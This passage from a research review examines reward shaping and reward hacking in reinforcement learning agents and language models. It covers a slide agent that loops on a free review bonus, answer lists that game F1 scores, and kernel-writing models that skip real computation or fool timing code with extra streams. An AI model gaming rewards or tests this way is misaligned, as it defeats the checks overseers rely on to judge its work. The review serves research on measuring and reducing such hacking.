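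After 200 training steps, the agent completed 46 of 48 test presentations, with an average quality of 0.724, up from 0.544 before training. By step 300, it made two useful calls and then asked to review the deck 33 times in a row. By step 1,000, it asked for a review on all 35 turns, so it made no slides and collected a reward of 0.01 per review, or 0.35 in total.

The review tool reported success every time, even with nothing to review. Writing a slide could fail.

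Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe their reward as potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The rewards for changes in quality fit that form, but the 0.01 bonus breaks the guarantee because the agent keeps every bonus it receives.

Over a whole presentation, however, finishing the deck would have earned more than the loop. A deck of average quality, finished in about 22 successful turns, earns roughly 0.72 + 0.22 + 0.1, or a little over 1. By the earlier test for dead ends and loops, the agent was therefore stuck in a poor policy, although it got there by exploiting a faulty reward term.

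The way training compared attempts probably led the agent into this behavior. The algorithm sampled two short continuations of the same prompt and compared their scores, with a penalty of 1 for a failed call and 2 for an unreadable one. A seven-slide deck with a quality of 0.72 gains about 0.1 per slide. If writing a slide gains 0.1 when it works and loses 1 when it fails, it scores higher on average than a harmless review only if it works more than about 91% of the time. With only two attempts per group, normalization also turns any difference in score, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1.

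The training reward did not show that the agent was failing. Its average rose from about −0.95 in the first 50 steps to −0.59 just after step 200, and to around −0.1 after step 500, when the agent had stopped making slides altogether. The variety in the rewards at step 300 came from leftover behaviors of the untrained model, though the researchers first took it as a sign of healthy exploration. They found both the problem and the good version from step 200 by testing saved versions of the agent on real presentations.

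They blame the collapse on the 0.01 bonus, the groups of two, and the lack of a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but they didn't test these causes separately. They also observed the collapse in only one long run.

### Overlap with the right answer

Verma trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions, and tried several versions of its reward. These are one practitioner's runs, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. When the agent was rewarded only for correct answers, its performance levelled off after about 2,000 steps, below that of a published agent with 3 billion parameters. This was partly because many groups of attempts were entirely correct or entirely wrong.

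Verma then switched to *F1*, a measure of word overlap:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the agent's answer that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the agent's answer. Partly correct answers now earned some reward, so rewards differed between attempts again and training resumed.

But F1 can give an unacceptable answer a higher average reward than a single guess. Suppose the reference answer is "Vienna", and the agent assigns equal probability to Vienna, Prague and Budapest. Naming one city earns 1 a third of the time, for an average of 0.33. Listing all three gives P = 1/3 and R = 1, so it earns 0.5 every time. With n equally likely one-word answers, guessing one earns 1/n on average. Listing them all earns 2/(n + 1), which is higher for any n > 1, even though the list never exactly matches the reference.

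In Verma's runs, the F1 reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Longer or vaguer answers would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes.

F1 also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The agent often answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and then ignored what it found. Without a reward for its behaviour, it also made too many tool calls. This is a different fault from the slide-writing agent's, because F1 didn't reward the extra calls, though it didn't penalise them either.

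Verma's next reward added a score for answers supported by the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for the number of calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Verma reports that training collapsed with F1 alone but not with a reward that had several parts. However, the agent exploited the simple sum by earning the behaviour scores with wrong answers, so Verma replaced it with a reward that depended on correctness.

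Some of the largest improvements came from changes other than the reward. Raising the turn limit to four improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that need several searches. Before that, the agent had been running out of turns, which a different reward could not have fixed.

### Gating side rewards on correctness

*Correctness gating* means paying side rewards only when the answer is right. The training program first checks the answer and records c = 1 if it is correct and c = 0 if not. It then computes the side score, such as f = 1 for good formatting. Finally, it multiplies the two instead of adding them:

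- added: 0.8c + 0.2f
- gated: c · (0.8 + 0.2f)

The gated version is the one Lin and colleagues adopted. The weights in the added version are chosen here to match it.

| Response | Added | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards differ in only one row, but that row can change which policy is best. Suppose a patient agent keeps searching until it finds the right answer, which it does on 30% of questions, or reaches its length limit, which leaves the response unfinished and badly formatted. A hasty agent always gives a well-formatted answer early and is right 15% of the time. The added reward favors the hasty agent, which averages 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32, over the patient one, which averages 0.30. The gated reward favors the patient agent, which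 still averages 0.30, while the hasty one averages 0.15.

With the gate in place, the medical search agent's correctness score rose steadily and its formatting also improved. Lin and colleagues conclude that training will always exploit the weakest part of a reward, but two training curves, one for each reward, are too little evidence for that claim.

A penalty on searches can also teach an agent to give up on hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each search subtracts 0.03, and the agent has a 10% chance of answering a hard question correctly if it makes five searches. If the penalty always applies, the average reward for trying is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the agent does better by giving up at once and getting 0. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the average reward for trying is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, but a wrong answer after 50 searches then gets the same reward as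 a wrong answer after one.

With gating, the training signal again disappears when all attempts are wrong. For this reason, Lin and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy. Lian and colleagues counted a score for the length of the model's reasoning only when the click hit its target, and relied on cropping to make hits more common.

As a compromise, Verma's final reward uses a graded gate based on SiLU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for low inputs and rises almost in a straight line for high ones. Partly correct answers can therefore earn different amounts. But the gate is only as reliable as the measure of correctness that controls it. If that measure is F1, the list of three cities partly opens the gate.

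Gating also doesn't make the rewarded behaviour useful. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison with an existing method that gives a bonus if the answer is correct and the model has used at least one tool. The model used its tools more, but many of the calls were redundant, and it often settled on an answer before making them. Compared with rewarding answers alone, the bonus raised the score on rotated documents from 62.6 to 71.1 but lowered accuracy on chart questions from 37.6% to 35.2%. The model couldn't earn the bonus with a wrong answer, but it could still earn it by making pointless tool calls on questions it was going to get right anyway.

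### Why the clicking reward held up

Verma rates continuous rewards by how closely they match the goal. Overlap between image regions is essentially the goal and is hard to game. Word overlap only partly matches the goal, and graded test scores in coding are a mixed case. The results above fit this ranking. A model generally has to click closer to the target to raise a distance-based click reward, and clicking closer also gets it more hits. A search agent, however, can raise its format score without searching better.

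The clicking reward is still a proxy, and it can rank a miss above a hit. For a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high, a click in the corner is a hit and earns a GUI-G² point reward of 0.37, while a click 60 pixels to the side of the centre is a miss and earns 0.49. UI-AGILE avoids this with a distance measure that follows the button's rectangular edges.

The coverage reward can also be exploited. If the predicted box is 300 pixels off to one side, the coverage term is 0.01 for a box of the right size and 0.24 for a box three times as wide and high, so a model that can't locate the button can get a higher reward by drawing a bigger box. This does little harm because only the centre of the box counts as the click, and once the centre is right, the oversized box lowers the coverage term from 1 to 0.6. In both examples, moving the click towards the centre still raises the reward, so neither gives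 the model an incentive to keep missing. The results on ScreenSpot-v2 support this, because the benchmark counts hits and does not use the bell-shaped rewards.

A reward that measures positions on a screen can still be exploited. The drawing-tool study also rewarded zooming, and its overlap score weighted extra area only a tenth as heavily as missed area so that generous crops would score well. If the target fills 10% of the picture, zooming to the whole picture reveals nothing new but scores 0.69 under this formula, compared with 0.18 under ordinary F1. The lenient version still worked better, raising accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 42.9% to 46.3%.

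The bigger limitation is that a distance reward needs a known target. Clicking benchmarks supply one for each instruction, but an agent that books a trip or fills in a tax form has to choose its own sequence of clicks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, note that such tasks typically run for 50 to 200 steps, with a reward of 1 for completion and nothing before that. Designers can add checks along the way, such as whether the agent reached a certain page, but Hu and colleagues caution against assuming that these checks are complete or impossible to game. An agent booking a trip could be rewarded for reaching the payment page even if it had chosen the wrong dates.

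## How often agents exploit these rewards

The reported rate of reward hacking depends on what the researchers counted. Suppose a laboratory writes ten reward functions, and seven of them give some clearly bad behaviour a higher return than a better one. It trains ten agents on each function. Under three of the seven flawed functions, half the agents discover the bad behaviour halfway through training and keep it. A paper could then report a rate of 70% by counting flawed functions, 15% by counting training runs that end in hacking, or 7.5% by counting episodes that show it.

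Counting the runs that end in hacking also requires a cut-off. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model ten times in each setup. They call a model hacked when responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or when its accuracy falls below half the original level. A model that cheats on 30% of problems and solves 40% can count as not hacked. They also report the trained model's average rate of hacking for tasks where hacking builds up gradually, such as writing biographies for a reward that rises with the number of facts.

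A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that agents could in principle exploit nearly every reward, so counting exploitable rewards is less informative than measuring how severe the flaws are or how often agents find them.

### An audit of driving rewards

The best evidence on reward functions comes from self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training simulated or real cars with reinforcement learning, including every one they found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Some of the shaping terms were continuous, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or far from other vehicles. Others were simple penalties, such as one for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

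Knox and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole reward for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the task's own reward or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

They then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to score both, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

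Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1 km route and loses 100 points for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked returns 0. A designer who compares the penalty with the reward for a single metre can miss this, because the car has collected 500 of those rewards by the time it crashes. Many participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment made this mistake.

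Raising the penalty to 1,000 gives the crash a return of −500, so the reward now ranks the two drives correctly. But very dangerous driving can still score higher than staying parked. The penalty cancels the points from 1,000 metres of progress, so a car that averages one crash per kilometre scores the same as a parked car. To make the car stay parked unless it can average 100,000 km between crashes, the penalty would have to be 100 million points.

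Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest one, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States do, and still break even.

These calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. In the invented example, discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than the reward for progress, because the crash comes last. At γ = 0.99 and one metre per step, the first 500 metres are worth about 99 points and a crash penalty of 1,000 is worth less than 7, so crashing is again better than staying parked, by about 93 points.

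The seven-out-of-nine figure doesn't mean that seven of the trained cars learned to crash. In the invented example, finishing the route returns 1,000, more than either of the other drives, so a car that learns to drive safely has no incentive to crash and may never exploit the flaw. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely, because the reward still favours setting off, though a crash in simulation hurts nobody.

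The safety comparison faces two fair objections. First, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world crash rates are the wrong standard. Second, a realistic penalty might teach an agent early in training to stay parked forever. Knox and colleagues discuss this worry too, and propose keeping the realistic penalty in the true objective but starting training with a smaller one and increasing it as the car improves. Even so, the seven rankings are wrong for any real car, and they come from peer-reviewed papers at respected venues.

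The sample is only nine rewards, all for one task, and they weren't drawn at random. Even if they had been drawn at random from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for the share of that population with the wrong ranking would run from about 40% to 97%.

### The loopholes that never reach publication

Knox and colleagues found only one clear case of a car learning to exploit its reward. The car in the racing game was rewarded partly for staying near the centre of the track. Fast drivers cut corners, but this car kept to the middle, and the researchers who trained it reported that this was one reason it didn't find the best line. The fault is mild because the car still raced, only more slowly than it could have.

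The audit found serious flaws in most of the rewards it could score but hardly any spectacular exploits. Knox and colleagues suggest that trial and error explains the difference. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. If a car had learned to drive in circles, its designers would have noticed, changed the reward and trained it again. The published paper would then describe the final reward and omit the earlier failure.

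Published work therefore undercounts hacking during development. It could even contain no blatant cases at all while every project had met several.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model to write fast code for graphics processors, is unusual in describing the loopholes its researchers closed. The model's task was to replace reference code with a faster version. Sometimes it just copied the reference code, which is correct but no faster. It also wrote a broken version with an instruction to run the reference code if that version failed, and it defined a new program that inherited everything from the reference. The researchers gave zero reward to any code containing words that indicated one of these tricks. A rate of exploitation measured after this change would include only the tricks that the checks missed.

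Most papers also give too little detail for an outsider to check the reward. Only one of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Most of the eight that used reward shaping evaluated their agents by other measures and didn't report the return. If such a paper reports frequent collisions, a reader can't tell whether the reward encouraged them or the agent failed to learn.

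Published examples can also make reward hacking seem more common than it is. The bicycle and the burning boat are famous because they are striking, while a gripper that reaches its target gets little attention. Lists of hacking cases don't include the total number of agents trained, so they can't show how often hacking occurs. Researchers who study hacking also choose settings where it occurs, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin.

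An early systematic study of the subject, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), also built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards. It examined what happens to a flawed proxy as the agent becomes more capable, for instance through a larger network or longer training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain level of ability. If this holds more widely, how often a reward is hacked depends on the agent's ability, and a reward that was safe with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one.

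### One episode in five

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) has the largest count of episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, and their labels agreed closely. They found hacking in 21.3% of the episodes. The rate was 28.7% in Atari video games and 16.2% in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to run or hop.

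The MuJoCo figure is the closest thing in the literature to a hacking rate for continuous rewards on robot-like tasks, but it depends heavily on what counts as the true objective. Shihab and colleagues chose energy efficiency. The usual MuJoCo locomotion rewards depend mainly on forward speed, with a small penalty for effort, so an agent that runs fast but wastes energy could count as hacking even though it does what most users of the benchmark want.

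Their definition of hacking is also broad. Nearly a fifth of the cases were classed as objective misalignment, which includes navigation agents that take inefficient routes. Some of those agents may be stuck rather than hacking. Without that category, the overall rate would be about 17%. Most cases (82%) were low or medium severity, and fewer than 4% were critical.

Some features of the design are hard to interpret:

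- Three of the 15 environments were built to provoke hacking, with names such as Proxy Trap. That should raise the overall rate, yet the highest rate came from ordinary Atari games such as Breakout and Pong.
- Two of the five algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, choose from a finite list of actions. The MuJoCo figures need continuous joint forces, so these algorithms can't control them unless someone first reduces the forces to a short list of options.
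- Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten repetitions make 750 runs, so the full set of 15,247 episodes contains only about 20 per run. But hacking typically appeared between episodes 200 and 800. The episodes must therefore be a selection from longer runs, and a selection from later in training would probably contain more hacking.

Experts didn't label the other 13,091 episodes, so Shihab and colleagues used six automatic detectors and counted an episode as hacking if at least three flagged it. The rate in the full set was 23.7%, close to the experts' figure. This is weak confirmation, because the researchers had tuned the detectors on the expert-labelled episodes. They acknowledge that the procedure is circular and call the full-set figures exploratory.

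### Did dense rewards cause less hacking?

In the same paper, Shihab and colleagues report an experiment that goes against the usual complaint about shaped rewards. In five custom environments, they varied whether the reward was dense or sparse, closely or loosely aligned with the true objective, and simple or complex. They ran each of the eight combinations 15 times per environment, for a total of 600 runs.

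| Change to the reward | Effect on hacking frequency |
|---|---|
| Sparse to dense | −18.7 |
| Loosely to closely aligned | −31.2 |
| Simple to complex | +9.4 |

The text gives these effects as percentages, but they seem to be percentage points. From a starting rate of 40%, a fall of 18.7 percentage points leaves 21.3%, while a fall of 18.7% leaves 32.5%.

On either reading, dense rewards led to less hacking than sparse ones. This is plausible because a dense reward can guide an agent towards the intended behaviour before it finds a loophole, whereas an agent with a sparse reward may find a loophole first and have no signal to lead it away. Density reduced hacking by a further 7.6 points when the reward was closely aligned.

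The third row supports part of the complaint, though, because designers usually make a reward dense by adding terms, which also makes it more complex. If the two effects add up, a dense, complex reward has a hacking rate about 9 points lower than a sparse, simple one, roughly half the benefit of density alone. Alignment matters more than either density or complexity, and density doesn't guarantee it, as the unpenalized progress bonus shows.

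The experiment varied density but not continuity, so the result doesn't directly apply to formulas like the gripper's −d. Because the environments were custom-built, the size of each effect also depends on how the researchers wrote the good and bad versions of each reward. A more misleading "loosely aligned" reward would have made the measured effect of alignment larger.

The paper has since changed its title and focus. The new version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), presents a method that makes controlled changes to an agent's output or surroundings and checks whether the score depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or errors in simulated physics. The abstract still includes the 15 environments, five algorithms and 2,156 expert-labelled episodes.

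It also keeps the detection results, a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged episodes that contained hacking) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacking episodes that the method flagged). In the earlier version, the six detectors produced those results by voting together, and it would be surprising if a method based on controlled changes matched them to the decimal. The two abstracts may describe the same software in different terms, but until that is clear, the 21.3% and the effect of density are better treated as preliminary.

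### Rates per response in models that read images

Hacked responses are easier to count in language models, because another model can judge thousands of responses. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, and compared several hand-written scoring rules. The "outcome-only" rule scored the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusing. The "answer-aware" rule also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged whether each response was hacking, such as refusing a harmless question. The table shows the percentage it judged to be hacking, on questions with a clear right answer.

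| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 |

The answer-aware reward led to less hacking at each model size, and the larger models hacked less under either reward. This trend with size is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues' result might suggest, though the two studies measure different things. A larger model may start out better at the task, which would make a shortcut less necessary.

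Giving the reward more information didn't always help. A third rule added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for invented details, and the 2-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, with a rate of 36.7% on ambiguous questions. The model could earn the new points by mentioning objects it hadn't looked for.

Even for a single model, the rate depends on what the judge is asked. The judge classified 18.3% of the largest model's responses under the outcome-only reward as hacking. When it compared the model's responses with its responses from before reinforcement learning, it rated 54.9% as worse. The 54.9% includes responses that got worse for any reason, and the 18.3% may include faults the model had from the start.

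To isolate the effect of training, Yao and colleagues looked only at responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among responses in general, so the gains in reward had come disproportionately from hacking. The overall hacking rate alone wouldn't show this.

These rates are for deliberately imperfect rewards, and the judge is a model that makes mistakes. Because the rewards are sums of simple checks, the rates are weak evidence about smooth formulas. They do show that a rate can move from 42.6% to 11.9% within one task and one family of models.

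### Rewarding code for its speed

Code speed is one of the most natural continuous rewards for a language model. For example, the model may rewrite a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and get a higher reward the faster its version runs. Speed is easy to measure and needs no human judgement. KernelBench, a standard set of such tasks, includes reference code for comparison.

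Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, used the reward

C + C · min(speed-up, 3)

where C is 1 if the new code gives correct results and 0 otherwise. The speed-up is the reference code's running time divided by the new code's. This reward already has the correctness gate described in the previous section, and the cap at 3 limits the effect of freak measurements.

The formula still gives a high reward for very little work. A model can replace one trivial operation, such as a sum, and leave everything else to the reference code. The result is correct and runs at about the original speed, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. A proper rewrite that runs 1.5 times as fast scores 2.5 if it is correct and 0 if it contains a bug, so its average reward is higher only if it works more than 80% of the time. For a rewrite that triples the speed, the threshold is 50%.

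Liu and colleagues observed this behaviour, which they call *lazy optimization*. During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps.

They also found outright cheating. One kernel contained the required code but never ran it, and skipped the real computation when the program was in its default training mode. To catch this, their test system records which kernels run, measures the running time in both modes, and marks the code as incorrect if no new kernel runs.

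The clearest rate in this work comes from Liu and colleagues' test of an older released model, in which about 10% of the model's code for the easiest KernelBench tasks involved hacking. *AutoTriton* (2025) describes the model, which was trained to write kernels in a language called Triton. Its reward was zero for any code without the marker that labels a Triton kernel. This closed one loophole, but the model could still write a labelled kernel and never call it.

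But AutoTriton was rewarded only for correctness. The 10% rate comes from a pass/fail reward with an added rule, so it can't show whether rewarding speed increases or decreases hacking.

The hacking rate would be much higher than 10% if lazy optimization counted as hacking. On the middle level of KernelBench, 30.6% of AutoTriton's kernels were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. About seven in ten of the apparent successes brought little or no speedup. Some of those tasks may leave little room for improvement, so it would be wrong to call all of these kernels failures.

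Rewarding speed opens a loophole that a correctness reward doesn't have, because the model can interfere with the timing. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model learned to create extra *streams*, separate queues of work on the graphics processor, which the timing code didn't measure properly. The code appeared to run 18 times as fast while its real speed stayed the same. The median speed-up of the final system was 1.42, so without a cap the false result would earn far more reward than a typical real one. Dr. Kernel's capped formula would give the false result 4 and the median 2.42, which weakens the incentive to cheat without removing it.

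Li and colleagues warn that such tricks often take careful human inspection to detect. They tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, after finding that the five inputs used in earlier work were too few. Any measured hacking rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers looked for hacking.

The shape of the speed reward matters as well. *DRTriton* (2026) compared five versions with a small model on the easiest KernelBench tasks:

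| Speed reward | Correct (%) | Faster than the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 1 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| Power of 0.75 | 30.9 | 2.1 |
| Power of 0.5 | 30.9 | 5.2 |
| Power of 0.25 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| Logarithm | 42.3 | 18.6 |

The versions that flatten out at high speeds did best. They give relatively more credit for the first small improvement, which suits a model that rarely produces extreme ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 tasks, so 2.1% and 3.1% differ by one kernel, while 3.1% and 18.6% differ by 15. The comparison doesn't measure hacking, but it shows that a poorly shaped speed reward can fail because the model learns very little from it, so slow code doesn't necessarily mean that the model is cheating.

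### No general rate

None of these studies trained agents on a representative sample of hand-designed continuous rewards and counted how many agents exploited them, so the studies don't establish a general rate of exploitation.

None of the available figures directly measures how often agents exploit these rewards. Seven of nine driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout, but those rewards consisted of four numbers. Karwowski and colleagues' 19.3% concerns randomly generated proxies. The 16.2% for simulated running and hopping is the closest match, but it depends on a debatable true objective, and the paper's methods are still unclear. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

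They do support the more limited conclusion that flawed rewards are common, even in the work of experienced researchers, and that agents exploit only some of the flaws. No one knows how many flaws agents exploit during development, before designers repair the reward.

An average rate of exploitation might not help a designer much, because rates differ so sharply between rewards. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid tasks, agents looped in almost every episode when the progress reward had no penalty for retreating, but not when it had one. Averaging over equal numbers of the two rewards would give a rate of about 50%, which is far from the rate for either.

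Designers need to know the rate of hacking for their own reward, agent and task, but measuring it takes more training runs than most projects can do. If ten independent runs show no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Thirty runs without hacking lower that limit to about 10%. Watching more episodes from a single run doesn't have the same effect, because they all come from the same agent, which either found the loophole or didn't.

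## Methods that reduce tuning and exploitation

Researchers have also developed methods that leave less of the reward to the designer's guesswork. These methods replace different parts of the handwritten formula, but nearly all still need a reliable way to recognise success.

### Relabelling failures as successes

A gripper that misses its target has still reached some other point. Andrychowicz and colleagues built a training method on this fact in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), so that a success-only reward would be enough. The policy receives the goal as an input, which lets one network learn to reach many goals. Training repeats these steps:

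1. The policy runs an episode towards a chosen goal, earning −1 at each step away from the goal and 0 at it.
2. The program stores every step, with its goal and reward, in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. For each step, the program picks a few points that the gripper reached later in the episode. It stores a copy of the step with each of those points as the goal.
4. It recalculates the reward of every copy for the new goal.
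5. The learning algorithm draws random batches from the buffer and updates the policy.

Suppose an episode of 50 steps ends 80 cm from the target. Every step gets a reward of −1 under the original goal, but in copies of the episode that take its end point as the goal, the same movements lead to success. The copies are accurate because the goal affects the reward but not how the arm responds to a command. The method needs an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't choose.

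According to *ACDER* (2020), the best of four ways to choose the new goals was to take them from later in the same episode, with four or eight copies per step. With four copies, the 50 steps become 250, and 80% of the stored data has a substitute goal. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on relabelling, calls the result a dense learning signal. Strictly, the reward is still sparse, because a step scores higher only if it reaches the substitute goal, but even a failed episode now contains successes.

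The robot arm in these experiments learned to push, slide, and pick up and place objects. Relabelling worked better with success-only rewards than with shaped ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* takes this as a sign of how hard shaping is in practice, and says shaped rewards are often "a compromise on the metric we truly care about". Once relabelling supplies the learning signal, a distance term has less to add but keeps its faults, so the comparison doesn't show that shaping is useless without relabelling.

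Relabelling removes the width and the weights, and it gives the agent no straight-line distance to follow into a dead end. But it still depends on what the agent reaches by chance. If an arm never touches the object it should push, the object stays at its starting position, so every substitute goal is already met. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance. Relabelling also needs goals that a program can read from the state, so it is hard to apply to gaits, where a clumsy attempt has no obvious substitute goal.

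### Rewarding the steps that past successes share

A newer method builds the dense reward from the agent's own record. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add a second term to the success reward:

λ · log(w⁺ / w⁻), limited to between −λβ and λβ

Here w⁺ is the share of successful episodes that took this action in this state at this point in the episode, and w⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. If 60% of successes and 20% of failures took the action, the natural logarithm of w⁺/w⁻ is about 1.1. A real robot is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so the researchers train a classifier to tell successful episodes from failed ones and calculate the ratio from its output.

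They proved that the extra term doesn't change the best policy if the environment contains no randomness. The term gives the lowest possible score to any step that appears in no past success. If a step does appear in one, the agent can repeat the rest of that success. Doing so scores at least as well at every step as leaving the known route and also earns the success reward, so the agent never gains by leaving. The proof doesn't hold in a random environment, because the term would also reward a reckless action that once succeeded by luck.

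The method roughly halved the training needed to improve π₀, a large pretrained robot policy. It also sped up learning on real robots, where some randomness is unavoidable. But those policies already succeeded some of the time. If no attempt has ever succeeded, every step gets the same lowest score, so the reward is flat again.

### Rewards written by language models

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes and revises reward code. The designer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code and a *fitness function* that measures success. In each round, the program scores every candidate reward with the fitness function and adds feedback on the best one to the prompt. This automates the usual trial and error but requires many training runs. The fitness function must also be correct, because if it measured a brick's height from the wrong point, the search would favour whichever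 reward best trained the arm to flip bricks.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer candidates and tried to diagnose their faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and an agent trained on it for 500 episodes. If the agent's average reward exceeded 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20% of the time, a program warned the model about possible reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the program warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model could revise its code up to three times before a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes.

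The main tests used small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. These are average success rates over ten runs, in percent:

| Task | No shaping | First version | After refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
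| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

People had tuned the bonuses in the handwritten rewards, and agents trained with them succeeded every time on DoorKey-8×8. The refined reward did much better than the handwritten one on KeyCorridor, but that result is unstable. When Wang and colleagues repeated the method there with five runs, it averaged 55.2%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without shaping.

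Two faults recurred in the first versions of the code. The more damaging was *reward flooding*, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for each move forward, so 50 moves earned as much as a success reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The other fault was misreading the interface, for instance by treating the command "turn left" as a direction of travel. Bonuses too small to matter were rarer, but the audit gives no counts for any of these faults.

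In one run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. Holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door, and the agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. The language model removed the per-step bonus and rewarded progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. After two more revisions, the function had only one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still too long, and the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

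**How much the diagnosis helped.** The researchers varied what the language model received along with its old code:

| Feedback | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| The same, plus a general list of common faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| The same, plus a diagnosis of this function | 97.6 | 86.7 |

Much of the gain came from the general list, which a designer could include in the first prompt. Wang and colleagues tested that too, using a full description of the interface and warnings about the common faults from the start. The misread interfaces disappeared, and the first versions became much better:

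| Language model | Task | First version (%) | After refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the most promising row, Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four runs and left six unchanged. If refinement had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so this result is not significant even before correction. The benefit of refining a well-prompted reward remains unproven, though ten runs per row are too few to rule out a useful effect.

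The hacking warning could make a reward worse. Simulated runners have no success test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards of around 2,000. It therefore reported reward hacking every time, and the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

Trying several reward functions may be as useful as refining one. Ten agents trained on the same DoorKey-8×8 function had success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points across ten different functions. Picking the best of three functions after a short trial gave a success rate of 92.3%.

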